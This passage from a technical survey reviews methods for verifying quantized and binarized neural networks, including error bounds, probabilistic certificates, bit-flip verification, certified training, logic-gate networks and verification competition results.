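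They compared both kinds of zonotope with QEBVerif's symbolic analysis, run without its integer program, on ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the error range over all outputs, followed by the average time per run for the two slower methods. Plain zonotopes averaged at most 3 milliseconds at any radius.

| Radius | Width, plain zonotope | Width, constrained zonotope | Width, QEBVerif symbolic | Time, constrained zonotope | Time, QEBVerif symbolic |
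|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 0.09 s | 0.42 s |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 0.17 s | 0.49 s |
| 13 | 175 | 112 | 74 | 0.41 s | 0.61 s |
| 19 | 512 | 327 | 194 | 0.54 s | 0.64 s |
| 26 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 | 0.69 s | 0.66 s |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes reduced the average width by roughly 70% to 85% and the time by 65% to 80%. From radius 13 on, the symbolic analysis was tighter. Even plain zonotopes gave narrower ranges at the smallest radii, and over all runs they were nearly 300 times faster. The zonotope implementation is in Julia and QEBVerif is in Python, so some of this speedup may come from the programming language rather than the method.

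Most of the advantage of constrained zonotopes at small radii comes from the 6-bit networks. At radius 6, the average width with 6 bits was 5.1 for constrained zonotopes and 34.3 for the symbolic analysis. With 8 bits, the widths were 5.1 and 7.6. With 10 bits, the symbolic analysis did slightly better, with 2.8 against 3.7 for constrained zonotopes. Treating rounding and clamping jointly thus seems to help most when rounding is coarse, where the symbolic analysis had also done badly in its own tests.

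The weakness at large radii comes from analysing the networks separately. At radius 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so nearly all their width came from the size of the input region rather than quantization. Debbas and colleagues gave both networks the same noise symbols for the inputs, but the average width hardly changed. Each network still had its own symbols added by the activation functions, and over six hidden layers these probably account for most of the width.

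All 150 runs used variations of a single input point, so the radius at which one method overtakes the other may differ for other inputs. Debbas and colleagues suggest choosing the method based on the region's size. Running both takes little more than a second, and the overlap of their ranges is at least as tight as either range alone.

### Bounds that hold for most inputs

An error bound fails if the error exceeds it at even one input in the region. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, consider this too strict for many uses and require only that the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on a proportion γ of the region. They call γ a confidence level, but it is the proportion of the region where the bound holds, not the probability that the certificate is correct.

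SimCert first computes two linear functions of the input that enclose the difference between the networks, in the same way as earlier differential verifiers. It then treats the input as random and bounds the probability that either function goes beyond ε. An earlier framework for single networks, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality for this, which depends on how widely a random quantity can range. Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which also takes its variance into account:

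$$\Pr\left(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z] \ge t\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}Mt}\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance of *Z*, and *M* is the largest possible distance between *Z* and its mean. The bound is useful when the difference between two networks is rarely far from its average.

Their example has one input *x*, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and a difference that lies between 0.09*x* − 0.45 and 0.03*x* + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. Direct calculation guarantees a much higher 77.8%, because the upper function never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one is at least −0.5 whenever *x* is at least −0.556. This calculation is trivial with one input but becomes harder with many, where general inequalities are more useful.

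On MNIST networks with three and four layers of 1,024 neurons, Li and colleagues let 15 pixels vary and searched for the largest radius at which the original and quantized networks' outputs differed by at most ε on 99.99% of the region. Using Bernstein's inequality increased the certified radius from 0.021 to 0.032 for the three-layer network and from 0.012 to 0.017 for the four-layer network. They also compared the probabilistic bounds with a worst-case bound on a CIFAR-10 network compressed by pruning, which removes neurons instead of rounding numbers. For this network, requiring the guarantee to hold on 99.99% of the region instead of all of it increased the certified radius by 9% to 20%.

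That is a modest gain for losing the guarantee on some inputs, and random testing can support a similar claim. If about 46,000 random inputs all stay within ε, then at least 99.99% of the region does too, with 99% confidence. SimCert's bound is certain rather than statistical, but neither method protects against an attacker who searches for the remaining inputs.

SimCert's equations also model the quantization of weights and biases but not the rounding and clamping of activations, so the certificates apply to devices that store weights in a few bits and compute in higher precision. In QEBVerif's small example, with a radius of 1, quantizing everything instead of only the weights raises the maximum error from 0.044 to 0.067.

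Pei Huang and most of his co-authors on EQV kept the worst-case requirement and used more computing power instead. *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* (2024) examines whether a quantized network and its floating-point original stay equivalent up to a tolerance δ. According to Li and colleagues, mixed-integer solvers alone scaled poorly on this problem, so Huang and his co-authors divided each property into parts and distributed them over a computing cluster in two tiers. QEBVerif passes the same kind of question to its integer program, which left about a ninth of the test questions unsettled after an hour each on a single machine.

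### Bits that flip after deployment

All these methods assume the device uses the weights the verifier analysed. Ageing memory, radiation or deliberate interference can later change the stored bits. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) introduced BFAVerifier, which tries to prove that flipping up to a stated number of weight bits cannot break a given property.

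A flipped bit can change a weight far more than rounding does. The six-bit weight 13, for example, is stored as 001101. Flipping the last bit gives 12, but flipping the first, which determines the sign, gives −19. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, whereas this flip moves it by 32 steps. An argument that assumes errors are small will therefore rarely cover such a flip.

Checking every altered network separately soon becomes impractical. A network with 80,000 8-bit weights has 640,000 weight bits, so there are 640,000 networks with one flipped bit and about 200 billion with two. Each network needs a proof for the entire input region.

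BFAVerifier therefore starts with a reachability analysis in which a weight can be a set of possible values instead of a single number. The neuron from the earlier examples has inputs 10 and 2, weights 13 and −6, and a scaled bias of 32. A single flip can turn the weight 13 into 12, 15, 9, 5, 29 or −19, all of which lie between −19 and 29. If *w* is the altered weight, the total is 10*w* + 20, which lies between −170 and 310. After division by 16, rounding and clamping, the output lies between 0 and 19, compared with 9 for the intact weight. If the rest of the network satisfies the property for every output in this range, none of the six flips can violate it, and they don't need to be checked separately.

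The range also contains outputs that no single flip produces, since the only possible outputs are 0, 4, 7, 9, 11 and 19. The analysis may therefore fail even though every altered network is safe. Treating the sign bit separately would help, because the other five flips leave the weight between 5 and 29 and the output between 4 and 19.

When the reachability analysis is inconclusive, BFAVerifier uses an exact mixed-integer linear program. Bit flips suit this kind of program because each one is a yes-or-no choice. If *f*₀ to *f*₅ are 1 for the bits that flip and 0 for the others, counting from the last bit, the altered weight is

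$$13 - f_0 + 2f_1 - 4f_2 - 8f_3 + 16f_4 - 32f_5$$

Multiplying an activation by a weight whose bits may flip gives products of a 0-or-1 variable and a bounded integer, which a few linear inequalities can represent exactly. A further constraint can limit the total number of flips. The solver searches for flips and an input that together violate the property. This is harder than ordinary robustness verification, which searches only over inputs.

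## Building low-precision networks that can be verified (2023 to 2026)

Exact verifiers for multi-bit networks work on networks that are already trained, and they often fail on those with more than a few hundred neurons. The alternative is to build networks that take less computation to verify. In 2020, Jia and Rinard used sparse training to make binarized networks thousands of times faster to verify. Later researchers tried the idea on multi-bit networks and on networks built from logic gates. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) uses a required property to determine a binarized network's hyper-parameters before training starts.

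### Intervals through rounding and clamping

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, trained 8-bit networks so that simple interval bounds would prove most images robust. They store each interval as a centre μ and a radius *r*. For a neuron with weights *w*_j and bias *b*, the interval of the weighted sum has

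$$\mu' = \sum_j w_j\,\mu_j + b, \qquad r' = \sum_j |w_j|\,r_j$$

Rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the method simply applies them to both ends of the interval.

The example neuron has weights 13 and −6. For inputs of 9 to 11 and 1 to 3, its sum has centre 150 and radius 13 + 6 = 19, so it ranges from 131 to 169, as before. Dividing by 16 and rounding down, as Lechner and his co-authors do, gives an output between 8 and 10.

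These bounds are exact for a single neuron, because some input in the region reaches each bound. Rounding does not loosen them, whereas methods that enclose the rounding function between straight lines always include some impossible values. The bounds loosen only because the method treats each layer's inputs as independent. Each layer takes two matrix multiplications, one for the centres and one for the radii, which a graphics processor can do quickly.

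### Training on the bounds

The network classifies every image in the region correctly if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. Training minimizes the amount by which the bounds miss this goal:

$$L = \sum_{i \ne c} \max\left(0,\; \overline{y}_i - \underline{y}_c\right)$$

Here *c* is the correct class, and overlines and underlines mark upper and lower bounds. If the correct class scores at least 9 and two other classes score at most 11 and 7, the loss is 2. A loss of 0 means the bounds prove the image robust, except when two bounds are equal.

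Rounding has no useful gradient, so Lechner and colleagues rounded the weights, biases and bounds in the forward pass and computed gradients in the backward pass as if no rounding had occurred. Courbariaux and colleagues had handled the sign function the same way.

Training began with 5,000 steps without intervals, and then the allowed change per pixel rose slowly from 0 to 4. The proofs take little computation, but training took 5 million steps with 512 images each, or about 43,000 passes over the MNIST training images.

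### A complete check by splitting

To verify a trained network, Lechner and colleagues first compute bounds on its output over the whole input region. If the bounds don't prove robustness, a gradient-based attack searches the region for a misclassified image. If the attack finds none, the method halves the region along the pixel with the widest range and repeats the procedure on both halves.

This check is complete for every quantized network of this kind, however it was trained. A region of real-valued inputs can be halved forever, but this region contains finitely many integer inputs, so repeated halving eventually leaves single images, for which the bounds are exact.

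The splitting made little difference. When each of 784 pixels may change by up to 4, the region contains about 10^748 images, and the time limit was 20 seconds. At that size, splitting reduced the share of undecided images from 3.51% to 3.47% on MNIST and from 19.23% to 18.51% on Fashion-MNIST, or by about 4 and 72 of the 10,000 test images in each set. Nearly all the proofs came from a single pass of intervals through a network trained for that purpose.

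These networks are far larger than the ones other exact methods handle. The MNIST network has five convolutional layers and, by its published dimensions, more than 50,000 hidden neurons. EQV's largest network, from Huang and colleagues, had 1,024, so EQV holds the size record only among multi-bit networks trained in the ordinary way.

The size also creates a possible soundness problem. If the graphics processor simulates the integers in 32-bit floating point, it represents sums exactly only up to about 16.8 million. A neuron in the last convolutional layer adds 3,456 products of 8-bit numbers, and the total could exceed 50 million. Actual sums are probably much smaller, but an exact proof would need to rule out sums above 16.8 million.

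### Verified accuracy

The table shows the share of test images that each network classified correctly and the share that the method also proved robust. Weight decay is a training penalty that keeps weights small.

| Data set | Weight decay | Ordinary accuracy | Verified, change of 1 | Verified, change of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0001 | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
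| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

For a change of 4, Henzinger and colleagues had reported verified accuracies of 53% on MNIST and 36% on Fashion-MNIST for much smaller, conventionally trained networks. On MNIST the new networks were both more accurate and more robust. Since 3.47% of the MNIST images remained undecided, the true robust accuracy could be as high as 99.1%. On Fashion-MNIST it lies between 59.8% and 78.3%.

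On CIFAR-10, the network was either accurate or provably robust, but not both. On all three data sets, larger networks were accurate but could not be proved robust. Lechner and colleagues traced this to the clamp. Suppose a neuron's sum is 120 for the original image but ranges from −40 to 300 over the region. An 8-bit clamp turns this range into 0 to 255, and a small change to the weights does not move either end. The gradient is then zero, so training cannot narrow the interval. An ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, so the upper end would still produce a gradient. Stronger weight decay keeps the intervals inside the clamp's range, but it also lowers accuracy. Lechner and colleagues suggest choosing each layer's number range to fit the intervals instead of the values that single images produce.

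Low precision doesn't itself prevent robustness. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any set of one-dimensional integer inputs whose surrounding regions do not overlap, some quantized ReLU network classifies every region correctly. A continuous function can't always do this, because it cannot jump from one class to another where two regions touch, while integer regions have a gap between them. Their network is essentially a look-up table, with a group of neurons for each input value *x* that outputs 1 at *x* and 0 at every other integer. (The formula printed in the proof gives 0 at *x* too, but ReLU(*d* + 1) − 2ReLU(*d*) + ReLU(*d* − 1) works, where *d* is the distance from *x*.) The theorem does not address whether training would find such a network, and a table of this kind would be far too large for images.

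### Choosing the bit width of each layer

An engineer who already has a good real-valued network may prefer to keep its weights and choose only how many bits to round them to in each layer. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Five layers with 1 to 8 bits each give 32,768 combinations, and each combination would need its own proof because robustness does not always increase with the number of bits.

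*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*, by Yedi Zhang and others (2024), works backward from the property that the quantized network must satisfy. For each layer, the method computes a region of values that preserves the property, then chooses a bit width that keeps the quantized values inside that region. The layers can have different widths, each with a reason why it is safe.

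The earlier margin of 0.37*a* + 0.37*b* − 0.63*c* illustrates the principle. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are the outputs of a hidden layer, with values between 0.95 and 1. If rounding can move each of them by up to δ, the smallest margin is

$$0.74\,(0.95-\delta) - 0.63\,(1+\delta) = 0.073 - 1.37\,\delta$$

This is positive when δ is below about 0.053, so the safe region extends 0.053 beyond the original values on each side. Rounding to three fractional bits can move a value by up to 0.0625, which exceeds this margin. Rounding to four bits can move it by at most 0.031, which leaves about 0.022 for errors from the layer's own weights. That remainder determines how precisely the layer must store its weights and how much error it can accept from the layer before it.

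An argument based on the largest possible rounding error can require more bits than necessary. With three fractional bits, every value from 0.95 to 1 rounds to 1, and the margin is 0.11. A method that computes which values the quantized layer can produce would show that three bits are enough here. The exact safe region is also slow to compute for a large layer. A smaller region inside it still gives a valid proof, but may rule out safe bit widths.

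Another option is to choose bit widths by trial and error with a verifier. *CEG4N* (2022) uses counterexamples, which are inputs that expose a problem with one quantization, to refine the next.

### Networks made of logic gates

Much of the difficulty in verifying quantized networks comes from weighted sums. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied networks without them, which Felix Petersen and colleagues had introduced in 2022. Each neuron is a logic gate that applies one of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, such as AND or XOR. The connections between gates are random and fixed, so training only chooses each gate's function. Each gate starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 functions, in a form that accepts values between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture's weights, and after training each gate keeps a single function.

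The last layer has an equal number of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose gates output the most ones. The confidence of the prediction is that class's share of all the ones. If one class has three ones and the other has one, the confidence is 0.75.

A SAT solver can represent such a network almost directly. An AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and output *g* needs three clauses:

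- *g* is false or *a* is true;
- *g* is false or *b* is true;
- *g* is true, or *a* is false, or *b* is false.

Each gate needs at most four clauses, so the gates in the study's largest networks, which had three layers of 300, need at most 3,600 in total. By comparison, a single 8-bit neuron with 100 inputs can need about 80,000. The encoding also needs a sorting circuit to count the ones for each class.

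Kresse and colleagues used this encoding to prove global properties, which cover all possible inputs rather than only those near a given input. For fairness, the formula contains two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender. It requires the copies to predict different classes and the first prediction to have a confidence above κ. If the solver finds no solution, changing the attribute can never change a prediction with a confidence above κ. A binary search then finds the smallest such κ to within 0.05. For robustness, the categorical inputs stay the same, while each numerical input may change by a few steps on a scale of at most 20.

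The five test problems used tables of personal data with 7 to 16 attributes, including credit applications, court records and the Adult census data. Individual fairness queries on two of the networks took less than 10 seconds. Full searches for κ finished within the eight-hour limit on every data set except German Credit, where most networks with more than 100 gates per layer timed out. Larger output layers slowed the solver substantially, while larger earlier layers had little effect, so comparing scores seems to be harder for the solver than handling the gates.

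Networks with 300 gates in the output layer and 150 in each earlier layer were 83.4% accurate on Adult. About three-quarters of the people in that data set belong to the lower income group, so the improvement over always predicting that group is modest, but conventional networks in earlier fairness studies achieved similar results. In one of those studies, by Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan, no conventional network was proved fair, because every query either produced a violation or timed out. The comparison somewhat favours the logic-gate networks, because Biswas and Rajan required fairness for all predictions, while Kresse and colleagues excluded low-confidence ones.

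A proof that excludes low-confidence inputs can end up covering no inputs. When each numerical attribute in the Adult dataset could change by four or five steps, no input reached the confidence at which the network was provably robust. Kresse and colleagues checked for such cases and reported them, which earlier work on the same property had not done.

Logic-gate networks can also learn MNIST and CIFAR-10, but this study did not verify any image classifiers. Adrien Benamira and others had proved local robustness for a related type of network in 2024. It is not yet known whether the small formulas stay easy to solve when a network needs many thousands of gates.

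### Traffic signs in the verification competition

The annual verification competition has included a binarized benchmark since 2023. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara contributed three networks that recognize 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They chose the architectures for accuracy, so the benchmark is a useful test of binarized networks not trained for verification. The table shows the networks' sizes and their accuracy on German, Belgian and Chinese signs.

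| Image size | One-bit parameters | Real parameters | German | Belgian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 904,288 | 832 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% | not tested | not tested |

The real-valued parameters belong to batch normalization. The network without them is much less accurate, although its smaller input images may account for part of the difference.

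The questions allow every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). With three images per network, this gives 45 questions, each with an eight-minute limit. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that only four of the seven competing tools produced any results that year. The benchmark stayed in the competition, and by 2026 it had received enough votes from participants to be placed in the main track.

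*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools, none of which specializes in binarized networks. Seven claimed to support the traffic-sign benchmark, but only α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, which took the first three places overall, took part in every benchmark of the main track. Each benchmark gives the best tool 100 points and the others a proportional score. α,β-CROWN earned 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, so it must have scored at least 44% as much as the best tool on the traffic signs. These relative scores do not show how many of the 45 questions any tool settled, and even the best tool may have settled few.

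The sign function is difficult for these tools because most of them rely on bound propagation. If the interval for a neuron's sum includes the threshold, the output can be either −1 or +1, however narrow the interval is. After a few layers, many neurons may be undetermined, and the tool has to split the problem into cases. Finding a counterexample is easier, since one misclassified image is enough.

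In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. Across the 3,373 questions of the main track, Agate did so 955 times, NeuralSAT 94 times, nnenum 58 times, α,β-CROWN once and Vibecheck never. A late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples contributed to Agate's total. These counts combine all 24 benchmarks, so they don't show how reliable the tools were on binarized networks.

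Binarized networks also fit poorly with the way the competition checks counterexamples. The organizers run the network on the submitted input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the outputs miss the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, because small rounding differences are normal. But with a sign function, a tiny difference in a sum close to the threshold flips a neuron from −1 to +1, which can change the final scores by whole units. A counterexample submitted in good faith could then miss the violation by far more than the tolerance allows.

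When a tool reports that no violation exists, a checkable proof would settle any disagreement. Yang and colleagues already produce such proofs for small binarized networks, and the competition's organizers list proofs as a long-term goal for all tools.

### The price in accuracy

The table roughly compares low-precision and real-valued networks on CIFAR-10, all trained to be provably robust. The real-valued networks come from another benchmark in the 2026 competition, for which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. For the 8-bit network, a change of 1 is assumed to mean one of 255 grey levels.

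| Source | Arithmetic | Largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard | Binarized | 2/255 | 47.4% | 30.5% |
| Ladner and colleagues | Real-valued | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Lechner and colleagues | 8-bit | 4/255 | 30.0% | 22.4% |
| Jia and Rinard | Binarized | 8/255 | 35.0% | 22.6% |
| Ladner and colleagues | Real-valued | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

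The real-valued networks are clearly better on both measures, although they also benefit from several more years of research on robust training. Low precision by itself explains little of the gap, since the binarized CIFAR-10 network of Courbariaux et al. was only about 2.5 points less accurate than the best full-precision network in their comparison. Most of the loss appears when the network must also be provably robust.

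In return, the proofs for binarized networks are exact and took Jia and Rinard's solver only a fraction of a second per image. On the real-valued networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds for between 1.3% and 14.3% of the CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. Its proofs also apply only to real-valued arithmetic, so a developer who quantized one of these networks would have to verify it again or bound the quantization error.

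On MNIST, the 8-bit network lost no ordinary accuracy compared with earlier quantized networks, and it was provably robust on 95.6% of the images to changes of 4 grey levels, or about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jia and Rinard had proved their binarized networks robust on most MNIST images for much larger changes of 0.1 and even 0.3.

The 8-bit result on CIFAR-10 probably reflects the training method more than the arithmetic. An 8-bit network can represent any binarized network of the same shape and can usually imitate a real-valued one closely, so in principle it should match the better of the two. But it did no better than the binarized network at half the allowed change, which fits the finding that clamped intervals leave the training procedure without a gradient.
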